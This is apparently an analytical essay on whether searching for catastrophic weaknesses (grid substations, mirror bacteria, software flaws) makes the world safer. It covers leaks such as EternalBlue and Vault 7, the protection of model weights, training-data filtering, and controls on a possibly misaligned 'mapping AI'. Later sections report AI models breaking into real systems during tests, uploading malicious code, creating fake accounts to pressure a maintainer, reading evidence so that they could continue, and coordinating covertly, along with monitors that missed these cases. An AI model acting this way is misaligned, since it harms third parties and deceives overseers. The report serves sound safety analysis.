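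The rules also let owners choose the protections. Paul Parfomak of the Congressional Research Service judged in 2018 that the grid was probably more secure than it had been five years earlier, but not necessarily secure enough for the risks as the industry itself saw them. In December 2022, an attack in North Carolina left about 45,000 customers without power, some for days. FERC asked for a review of the rules, and the body that writes them advised against extending them to more substations.

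Replacing damaged equipment now takes longer. The Department of Energy estimated in 2014 that a company would wait five to 16 months for a large transformer. Ten years later, a presidential advisory council put the wait at about 18 months to four years. More than a decade after FERC's study, much of the weakness it described probably remains, so its list still needs protection.

FERC was nevertheless right to carry out the study. Owners with limited money can't guard every substation equally, and only a model of the whole grid could show which ones to guard first. But FERC's staff should have decided who would see the results before producing them.

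### Who needs to know

Whether it helps to find a weakness depends on what people could do about it afterwards, and so does the choice of whom to tell:

| What defenders can do | Example | Does finding it help? | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair it | Software flaws; critical substations | Yes, if they have the money and staff for repairs | Owners, and whoever pays |
| Keep it out of reach | Mirror bacteria | Yes, if people might otherwise create it unawares | Everyone who might build it, fund it or supply the parts |
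| Nothing | Bostrom's easy bomb | Almost never | As few people as possible |

A rule against looking for weaknesses that can't be repaired would have been a mistake in the case of mirror bacteria. In 2019, public money was paying for the first steps towards creating them. If Esvelt had decided that a danger with no cure wasn't worth investigating, that work would probably have continued.

Mirror bacteria were an unusually good case to investigate. Smith cites estimates that creating them would cost between $500 million and $1 billion, which puts them beyond nearly everyone who might want to kill at random. If the price had been $10,000, the same article in *Science* would have warned a few hundred scientists but also told a great many other people about a weapon they could afford to make. The investigators also found the danger by reading and argument, without making anything, so their work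 did not bring mirror bacteria closer to being created. Virus hunters, by contrast, can't confirm that a virus is dangerous without experiments that would help an attacker.

A searcher can't know whether a weakness will have a remedy, but can often tell who else is working in the area. If well-meaning researchers are already heading towards the weakness, searching ahead of them may keep them from causing a catastrophe by mistake. If only an attacker would have reason to look there, the search mostly helps the attacker. Esvelt's public case against virus hunting follows the same logic, since he told researchers which experiments to avoid without naming a virus they should fear.

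Defenders could use AI to look ahead in this way. The mirror-bacteria group took years to put together facts that chemists, biologists and immunologists had already published separately, and AI can read across those fields in days. It could compare research plans with what other specialists know and flag a plan that seems likely to lead to catastrophe, without working out how to cause one. Those warned could consult privately first, as Relman did, and publish only if the danger was expensive to create and many people needed to avoid it.

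Nobody could usefully warn others about a weakness like Bostrom's easy bomb without giving away the trick. Someone who stumbled on one would do best to stop investigating and keep no written record. She might consult one or two people she trusts in case she is wrong, as the discoverers of a botulinum toxin were when they thought it was untreatable. If a mapping AI found the weakness, its operators would also have to delete the records of its work, but anyone else with a similar model could still ask it the same question.

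## How well have governments and companies kept such findings secret?

Defenders have to keep their findings secret until the repairs are done. Spy agencies and software companies have long had to keep similar secrets. Apart from a few cases like the leaked study of the power grid, the evidence on how well such secrets have been kept concerns software flaws.

### EternalBlue

The costliest known leak involved EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story syndicated in the Daily Herald. One former NSA employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite".

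NSA staff knew that the EternalBlue exploit was dangerous. In the early years, a senior supervisor had to approve each target, partly because the exploit tended to crash the computers it attacked. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft, since anyone who obtained the exploit could have used it against the US Department of Defense, but the agency kept it secret.

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. It is still unclear how the group got them. Former officials said the tools were identical to ones taken by Harold Martin, a contractor who allegedly took almost the agency's whole library. The Obama administration decided that the tools had lost much of their value and that the NSA should warn the makers of the affected software. The date of the warning to Microsoft isn't public, and Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported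 Critical Flaw To Microsoft* says the company would not confirm that the NSA was its source.

Microsoft released a patch for EternalBlue in March 2017, seven months after the Shadow Brokers first appeared. The group published EternalBlue about a month later, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. If the group had published it in August 2016, defenders would have had no patch.

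Criminals' and spies' use of the tool became obvious on 12 May, when WannaCry, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands a ransom, used a modified EternalBlue to spread through hospitals, schools and businesses. The White House blamed North Korea and said the attack disabled hundreds of thousands of computers in over 150 countries. Estimates of the cost run to billions of dollars. A programmer limited the damage by finding a kill switch in the code and using it.

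NotPetya followed in June, spreading from the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm to companies around the world. The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017) reported that it used the same flaw. The drug maker Merck lost about $870 million and the shipping company Maersk about $300 million. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion and, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Russia to Blame for Last June’s NotPetya Cyber Attack* (2018), blamed Russia.

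The patch had been available for two months before WannaCry and for more than three before NotPetya, so EternalBlue worked only on computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch. NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to reach updated computers on the same network, so the leak wasn't responsible for all of the $10 billion. But the leak helped attackers a lot, because the Shadow Brokers had released a working exploit that even a novice could use, rather than a description of the flaw.

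A defensive mapping effort would have told Microsoft about the flaw at the start, giving owners more than five years to update their computers. Much of the harm therefore came from the NSA's decision to keep the flaw for its own use, and is weak evidence against searching for flaws to repair them. The purpose of the search matters less if defenders can't report what they find, because a thief could use Anthropic's backlog of unreported flaws regardless of why the company holds them.

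### Deciding which flaws to keep

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a flaw secret or report it. In 2014, the president's National Security Council started a new version in which agencies including the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security reviewed flaws together. The rules were secret until November 2017, when the White House released a 14-page charter, described in Security Today's *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency* (2017).

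The charter also gives seats to civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and State. The members weigh how useful a flaw is to spies, police and the military against the harm it could do if someone else found it. That harm depends on how many people use the product, how likely others are to discover the flaw and whether a patch would reach most users. The charter exempts some flaws that the government has promised a partner it will keep confidential, and some that it uses in sensitive operations. The details of these exemptions are classified.

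The NSA's former director Keith Alexander said that the government reports about 90 per cent of the flaws it finds, and Schneier's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* quotes a figure of 91 per cent from Alexander's successor. Both figures give a trivial flaw the same weight as the one EternalBlue exploited. Flaws in widely used software do the most damage if they leak, because they open many targets. They are especially valuable to spies for the same reason, so the tenth that the government keeps probably includes many of the worst flaws.

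The 2017 charter still appears to be in force, although the security company Rapid7 has called for an update now that AI is finding so many flaws. The main change has been outside the process. In June 2026, an executive order told federal agencies to form a clearinghouse that would work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate searches for flaws and check the results. Its members include the director of the NSA, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The NSA protects government systems as well as spying, so it has a good reason to take part, but companies that report unrepaired flaws will want to know whether it can exploit them before they are fixed.

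### The CIA's missing compartments

In March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA investigated, and US Senator Wyden later published part of its findings in a letter to the director of national intelligence (Wyden, 2020).

The investigators concluded that an employee had taken the files in the spring of 2016. They could only estimate the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because the network didn't record what its users did. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year later. The investigators added that if a hostile state had taken the data and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

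The investigators also found that "most of our sensitive cyber weapons were not compartmented". Staff shared administrators' passwords, old files stayed available to users indefinitely, and no effective controls stopped people from copying data to portable drives. The unit had prepared no measures to limit the damage if its tools leaked. The investigators recommended separating knowledge, tools and people, and letting staff see only the exploits they needed.

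A folder called Gold, which held the finished versions of the tools, was better protected than the rest of the network. The investigators thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks didn't have it. WikiLeaks had published older versions of some tools even though Gold contained newer ones that were easier to use. This is weak evidence that compartments work. Gold was several terabytes, so the thief may have left it behind because it would have taken too long to copy. WikiLeaks also claimed that it had published only a small part of what it held, and it could have been saving the rest.

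With compartments, this thief might still have taken the tools he worked on himself, but he would have had access to much less of everyone else's work. Monitoring might have caught him a year earlier.

### The SharePoint attacks

Microsoft has a different problem because it deliberately shares its secrets with other companies. Since 2008, it has told security companies in its Microsoft Active Protections Program about flaws shortly before releasing the patches, so they can update their products to block attacks on customers who haven't installed the patches yet. By 2025 the programme had about 100 members. Most got 24 hours' notice and a few got up to two weeks, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025).

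In May 2025, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft planned to release a patch on 8 July. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that attackers were trying to exploit the flaws as early as 7 July. It names three groups based in China, two of them working for the state. The attackers eventually broke into more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

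Several security experts suspected that a member of the programme had tipped off the attackers. Members would have known about the flaw in advance, and at least 19 of them were Chinese. Dustin Childs, whose organisation rewards people for finding flaws, said that "a leak happened here somewhere". In an interview quoted by Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*, he pointed out that the attackers could also get round the patch released the next day.

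The timing looks suspicious, but a leak isn't the only possible explanation. About 50 days passed between the contest and the patch, so if the attackers had found the flaw themselves and struck on a random day, there was only about a 1 in 50 chance that they would start on the last one. But attackers have a reason to use an unpatched flaw just before the second Tuesday of each month, when Microsoft releases its patches. The attacks may also have started earlier, since the date is only that of the earliest attempt Microsoft detected.

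The attackers could have found the flaw without a leak. The contest created an attention hazard by showing publicly that SharePoint could be broken into, and the attackers then had seven weeks to work out how. Another researcher reproduced the attack with help from Google's AI model Gemini. The patch was also incomplete. teiss' *Microsoft knew of SharePoint security flaw but failed to effectively patch it* says security firms noticed a surge of attacks about ten days after the patch's release, so some attackers may have learned what they needed by studying the patch.

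Microsoft investigated but did not publicly establish that there had been a leak. Its spokesman told Claims Journal (2025) that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". Microsoft nevertheless changed the programme that July. Members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government would no longer receive code demonstrating a flaw, only a general description when the patch came out. Microsoft now gives these members general information six hours ahead. Other members get one to five days' notice or, in a few cases, an invitation to help test its guidance. The restricted members therefore have less time to protect their customers.

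In 2012, Microsoft expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech from its Active Protections Program (MAPP) for breaking a confidentiality agreement (Microsoft, *MAPP Update*, 2012). In 2021, it suspected two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email software before a worldwide hacking campaign.

About 200 monthly sets of patches had passed through the programme by July 2025. One is confirmed to have leaked and two more are suspected to have, which puts the leak rate at roughly 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of sets, or roughly a 6 to 17 per cent chance of a leak each year. That is a fairly good record for secrets shared among 100 companies, but most of these secrets had to be kept for only one day or two weeks. Some leaks may also have gone unnoticed.

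### China's reporting rule

Microsoft's new restrictions respond to a Chinese regulation that took effect in September 2021. It requires companies that do business in China to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* notes that the regulation also forbids people to give details of flaws to anyone overseas except the product's maker. The government seems willing to enforce the rule. It suspended a partnership with the technology company Alibaba for six months, apparently because Alibaba hadn't promptly reported a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software (Atlantic Council, *Dragon Tails*, 2022).

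*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes how the ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and the national computer emergency team. That team's partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian spy agency, and a company that has worked for the military and has links to a large hack in the United States. The spy agency also runs its own database, which in 2023 had 151 supporting companies whose membership terms required them to supply a combined total of at least 1,955 flaws a year.

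Chinese spies can clearly get the reports, but it is less clear how much they use them. Moriuchi and Ladd (2017) found signs that the spy agency assessed serious flaws for use in its operations before publishing them in its database, but their study predates the 2021 rule. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more zero-days in the year after the rule and thought the rule was a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

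They found better evidence that the reports don't help defenders as much as they should. A public Chinese database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run things like factories and power stations, used to publish a few hundred a year but published ten in 2022. If the ministry had been telling manufacturers about such flaws, the database should have published them once patches came out.

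More recent figures seem to point the other way. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* counted 12 zero-days used by Chinese groups in 2023, five in 2024 and ten in part of 2025, out of 104 worldwide. It suggests that China may be saving its best flaws for a crisis, but notes that outsiders see only some attacks. That may be right, but the argument is hard to test because both more attacks and fewer attacks would count as signs of misuse.

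AI will increase the number of reports. The Chinese security company 360 says its AI has found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, some of them in Microsoft Office (Insurance Journal, *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos*, 2026). That is about half the combined yearly minimum for all 151 companies.

The rule also means that findings from a Western mapping effort can legally reach the ministry. If Anthropic reports a flaw to a software maker that does business in China, the maker may have to tell the ministry within two days, perhaps weeks before it has a patch. Some foreign makers of industrial control systems already report flaws in their own products to the ministry. The two days start when a company learns of the flaw, so a finder can't gain time by helping it write the patch first.

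Cary and Del Rosso advised the United States not to copy China's central collection, partly because foreign spies would want to steal it. The new American clearinghouse is voluntary, but their warning about theft also applies if it keeps a central list of unrepaired flaws.

### Secrets that held

Some organisations have kept dangerous findings secret for a long time. In 1974, IBM researchers designing an encryption method discovered a powerful way of breaking codes, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their design against it and, after discussions with the NSA, didn't publish the attack. It stayed secret for about 16 years, until academics discovered it independently and published it around 1990.

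This is a good precedent for mapping, because the defenders found an attack, repaired their own system and kept quiet. But few people needed to know, and the design was repaired when hardly anyone had started using it. The private collection of exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied is closer to what a mapping AI would produce. Its exploits lasted almost seven years on average, which would have been impossible if the whole collection had become public early.

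A secret can also seem safer than it is to someone who doesn't know it has leaked. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German codes in the Second World War, and the public learned little about it until 1974. But one of them, John Cairncross, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union during the war.

Lists of famous leaks are therefore misleading in two ways. They leave out collections that nobody has stolen, because agencies don't announce that they still have their secrets, and this makes leaks look more common than they are. They also leave out thefts by people who kept quiet, as the CIA's investigators pointed out, which makes leaks look rarer.

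Neither error is easy to correct, but invented numbers can illustrate how much they matter. Suppose the NSA and CIA leaks were the only known thefts of large government collections in ten years. If five agencies in the world had such collections, there were two thefts in 50 agency-years, or 4 per cent a year. If 50 agencies had them, the rate was 0.4 per cent. If half of all thefts never become known, both rates double.

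| Assumption | Chance of theft in a year | Chance of theft during a ten-year repair |
|---|---|---|
| 50 collections, all thefts known | 0.4% | 4% |
| 50 collections, half of thefts known | 0.8% | 8% |
| 5 collections, all thefts known | 4% | 34% |
| 5 collections, half of thefts known | 8% | 57% |

The true rate for a mapping effort could lie outside this range. An effort that learned from the CIA's mistakes should do better than the CIA. But most AI companies have much smaller budgets and much less experience of keeping secrets than the NSA and the CIA had.

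### A much larger collection

Glasswing's partners found 129,000 flaws in four months. At the minimum rate that Cary and Del Rosso calculated, the companies supporting China's spy agency would take 66 years to supply that many. Glasswing's partners mostly search their own software, so a thief who broke into one of them would get only a small part of the total. A government that gathered the findings in one place to rank them would remove that protection.

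A complete list wouldn't be too large to steal, either. If each flaw took up five kilobytes, about two pages of plain text, all 129,000 would fit in 645 megabytes. The person who stole the CIA's data took at least 280 times as much. Working exploits and records of the search would make the collection larger, which is another reason to delete them once the repair team no longer needs them.

A larger collection of flaws is also more tempting to steal, and more people have to handle it. Microsoft's programme shares a few flaws at a time with about 100 companies, usually for no more than two weeks. A national mapping effort might have to share thousands of flaws with the owners of power stations, hospitals and water systems, in some cases for years. Small leaks would therefore be likely, even if each owner saw only its own weaknesses.

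Defenders should therefore prepare for a leak, which the CIA's unit failed to do. For each of the worst findings, they could write a warning in advance that tells owners what to disconnect or guard. They could also add false entries to the list, each describing a flaw in a decoy computer that nobody has any other reason to attack. An attempt to use one would suggest that somebody had stolen the list, and might alert the defenders long before they would otherwise have found out. The false entries wouldn't give early notice if the thief saved everything for a single attack, and a warning helps less if the weakness takes years to repair.

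## What if the mapping AI is stolen or cannot be trusted?

A mapping AI may know every finding because it produced them, whereas a human insider can betray only what he has seen. A thief who copies the AI's weights can also run it on as many computers as he can get, which no spy can do with a human insider. Defenders who use AI need to trust fewer people, but they have to guard a system that is worth far more to a thief than any one employee's knowledge. They also need to know that the system won't use the findings itself.

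### Where the findings sit

An AI system can hold findings in four places, and a thief would get something different from each:

| Place | What a thief gets | Can defenders delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Database of results | The weaknesses themselves, ready to use until someone repairs them | Yes, if they know where every copy is |
| The AI's memory and logs | The steps of the search, including working attacks and dead ends | Yes, but there may be millions of records |
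| Data for training later models | Whatever the developer copied from the logs and reports | Yes, until a model trains on it |
| The model's own parameters | The skill to search again, and any findings it learned in training | Only reliably by deleting the model |

Developers keep logs of what a model read, wrote and did during a task, and these transcripts are easy to overlook. A transcript might contain the complete attack that the AI wrote to confirm a flaw, even if the database describes that flaw in one line. When Anthropic looked for misbehaviour by its models in 2026, it had to search roughly 481 million transcripts.

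Outsiders sometimes need these records too. That September, Anthropic agreed to give METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts for an independent investigation. This was sensible, but it gives thieves another place to try to steal them. Less than two weeks earlier, METR (2026) had disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

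A thief could use a stolen database of vulnerabilities immediately, but it would become less useful as defenders fixed them. With a stolen model, the thief would have to repeat the search, but could also search programs written after the theft. For software, both the database and the model go out of date quickly. In biology, the database may need more protection than the model, because a thief with only the model would need a laboratory to repeat the years of experiments behind the database.

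People disagree about how useful a stolen model would be. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into almost all of the classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". He attributed this to the head of the NSA, and the agency declined to comment. More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. Both accounts could be true if the classified systems were badly protected. If the experts are right, a thief would gain little from Mythos that he couldn't get from a freely downloadable model.

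### How well companies protect model weights

Someone who steals a password or a key can use a model only on its developer's computers, where the developer can monitor him and cut off his access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that Anthropic disrupted over eight months. In June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with a government directive. It couldn't disable a model for a thief who had the weights. He could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which Generous and colleagues call "notoriously brittle".

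The usual standard for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues. It identifies 38 kinds of attack that could expose the weights and sets out five levels of security. The first level is meant to stop amateurs, and the fifth is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought companies would probably need help from government security agencies to reach the fifth level.

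Companies have promised much less than that. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended only the second level for models that could greatly help with serious cyberattacks. That May, Anthropic adopted a stricter standard for Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 security measures. The standard was meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but it excluded the attackers who would most want a mapping AI, namely sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target the company directly.

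One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave its network, which protects model weights because they are large. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and an alarm goes off if more than ten gigabytes leave in a day. A thief would need 200 days to take the model without setting off the alarm. But a 645-megabyte list of the flaws Glasswing's partners found would use less than a fifteenth of one day's limit. Companies that rely on this measure may therefore leave the AI's findings almost unprotected, even if they protect the AI fairly well.

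Outsiders can't easily check how well any of this works, because a company that published every detail of its security would help thieves. Companies can also miss gaps in their own protections. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in the classifiers guarding against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A flaw in the protection of weights could presumably last as long, though this gap had nothing to do with theft.

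A company can also change its safety promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic's current policy abandons its earlier unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but a government that paid for a mapping effort would want security commitments that the company couldn't revise by itself.

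### How findings get into later models

Findings can also spread through training data, even if nobody steals them. Developers often train new models on records of older models doing a task well, and records of a successful search for weaknesses would be excellent for this. Developers also collect much of their data from the internet, where published reports end up. Once a model has learned a finding, developers can't simply delete it. Researchers have methods for suppressing such knowledge, but a little further training often brings it back.

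Removing the dangerous material before training is safer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents about dangerous biology. They used a quick search for suspicious terms to pick out documents, then a smaller AI model to classify the doubtful ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

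The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training.

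The main limit of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. A thief who stole both a filtered mapping AI and its database could give the AI access to the database. The experiment also used small models and removed facts rather than skills. Filtering probably works best for facts that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as the accidents of evolution that Nielsen describes. It would help much less with a software flaw, because a model that found the flaw by reading the code could find it again the same way.

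Defenders should still keep their findings out of training data, since this takes little effort and protects the findings that are hardest to rediscover. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recommended filtering training data for a related reason, to reduce the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage people's work.

### If the mapping AI is the attacker

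Secrecy doesn't help if the mapping AI is itself misaligned, because the attacker would then be the AI, which would know each weakness before any person did. Its search for ways to cause a catastrophe would also raise little suspicion, since that would be its job. Generous and colleagues warn that a powerful AI outside human control could threaten the United States as seriously as a hostile state, and that it might be impossible to deter.

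A misaligned AI could search for weaknesses without being asked, but a mapping effort would give it the computing power and time it would otherwise have to find in secret.

The mapping AI could also leave its best findings off the list. Checking that the reported weaknesses are real wouldn't reveal the omissions. Defenders could ask another developer's model to search the same area and then compare the lists. Suppose the second model has a 60 per cent chance of finding any given weakness, independently of the first. If the mapping AI withheld five weaknesses, there would be a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one omission. But it may need to withhold only one, and the chance of catching that would be 60 per cent.

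All this assumes an AI with hostile goals of its own. Developers have not reported anything that extreme, but they have reported models that broke into real computers while trying to finish a task.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case and a longer investigation. In all four cases, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice machine. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online.

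In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python programs get their components, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it wasn't.

Anthropic tested that belief by rerunning the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. When the surroundings looked more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved almost the same. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it carry on.

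The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its target was real, though it continued in most reruns. The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had accidentally made its own target unreachable. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the model tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test kept it going. It then broke into someone else's machine and read one person's private information.

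In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models, and no goals beyond the assigned task. This is mildly reassuring, because an AI hoarding weaknesses for its own purposes would need to hide them. But recklessness alone could be disastrous in a mapping AI. If asked to confirm a weakness in a power grid, it might do so by attacking the grid.

Mythos 5 behaved worse in a separate test in which Britain's AISI deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the most serious run it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting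 it. The maintainer didn't accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported. The model can therefore deceive people, even though it concealed nothing in Anthropic's four cases.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the British test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

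Newer models behaved better in Anthropic's simulation of the worst case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If a mapping effort put a model in that situation ten times, a 30 per cent rate would still mean a 97 per cent chance of at least one harmful action. But Anthropic designed the situation to provoke this behaviour, and the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Their rate in the real world could be much lower.

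Better safeguards would also have prevented the break-ins. Anthropic thinks none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catch such behaviour. However, a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out changes to its monitoring and test environments.

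### Can anyone rule out misalignment?

Anthropic changed its explanation of the break-ins within six weeks. In July, it treated them mainly as operational failures, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. Its testing before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. The company's first search for such cases covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth incident, which went unnoticed for about seven months. A model trying to hide something would presumably be harder to catch.

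Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. But if a model did have it, the report rates a catastrophe as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The argument for low risk therefore depends heavily on the models not having such misalignment.

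*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

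METR (2026) had raised a related problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so good results are weaker evidence than they seem.

METR thinks the risk is low mainly because the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe. That can reassure a company that uses AI to write spreadsheets, but defenders who build a mapping AI want it to be as good as possible at finding ways to cause a catastrophe, so they would lose this reassurance. They would instead need much better evidence of alignment than anyone has yet produced, or a way to limit what the AI knows.

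### Narrow tools and separate copies

Defenders can limit what any one system knows by dividing the search among AIs, as they would among people. They could have each copy of a model examine one program and report what it found, then erase its memory of the task. They could also use narrow tools, such as a program that looks only for memory errors or a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins. A tool like that can't plan an attack on a power grid, and a thief could use it for only one part of the search.

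Separate copies of an AI are not fully independent, because they have the same weights. If one copy is misaligned, the others probably are too, and a thief who steals the weights gets the skills of every copy. Copies with internet access may also communicate. Muncaster reports that AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki during a research task. According to the group that found the posts, the agents shared answers and information about their surroundings. OpenAI confirmed the incident. Defenders who want to keep copies separate therefore have to run them on isolated networks rather than rely on instructions.

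Splitting up the AI also makes the search worse. If defenders have 1,000 minor weaknesses, some of which are dangerous only in pairs, one AI with access to them all can consider 499,500 pairs. If 20 copies each have access to a different 50, they can consider only 24,500 pairs in total, about 5 per cent. Generous and colleagues cite a study of important discoveries in materials science, which found that progress was more than 50 per cent slower on average when several human connections separated the researchers who knew the relevant concepts. AI can avoid that delay by combining knowledge from every field, but splitting it up brings some of the delay back.

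The more harm a single finding could do, the further the search should be split. For ordinary software, where repairs are often quick, a capable general model on an isolated network is probably worth the risk. In biology, where one unrepaired finding might be enough to cause a catastrophe, narrow tools are a better choice, even though they will miss dangers that a later, more general AI might find.

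## A worked estimate of when searching makes the world safer

Even when defenders are equally careful, searching for weaknesses can make the world safer in one field and more dangerous in another. The difference depends mostly on how soon attackers would find a weakness anyway, how long defenders take to repair it, and how likely the finding is to leak before then. The small illustrative model below combines these quantities. It is not a published result, and some of its inputs are guesses, so it is better for showing which quantities matter than for predicting real risks.

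### The model

Suppose an office block has an unlocked door that will stay unlocked for Y years unless somebody does something about it. Burglars find doors like this at an average rate of r a year. In any short stretch of time there is a small chance that they find it, and the chance that they miss it in every stretch for Y years works out as exp(−rY), where exp is the exponential function. The chance that they find it is therefore:

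1 − exp(−rY)

Now suppose an inspector searches the building and finds the door at once, but the locksmith needs T years to repair it. Until then, burglars can still find the door themselves, or they can learn about it from the inspector's notes, which leak at an average rate of l a year. Either is enough, so the two rates add up, and the chance becomes:

1 − exp(−(r + l)T)

The search makes the building safer if (r + l)T is less than rY, which is the same as:

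l < r(Y/T − 1)

If the door would have stayed unlocked for ten years and the repair takes three months, the part in brackets is 39. The search then reduces the risk as long as the notes leak at less than 39 times the rate at which burglars find doors. If the repair takes five years, the part in brackets is only 1.

The table applies this to four weaknesses that would each last ten years, assuming a leak rate of 0.1 a year, which is higher than any rate inferred from the NSA and CIA thefts. An r of 0.06 is roughly the rate at which others disclosed the flaws in the stockpile that Ablon and Bogart studied.

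| Situation | r | T | Chance without a search | Chance with a search | Search is harmful if l is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick repair | 0.06 | 3 months | 45% | 4% | 2.34 |
| Slow repair | 0.06 | 8 years | 45% | 72% | 0.015 |
| No repair | 0.06 | 10 years | 45% | 80% | 0 |
| Quick repair, many attackers searching | 2 | 3 months | Almost 100% | 41% | 78 |

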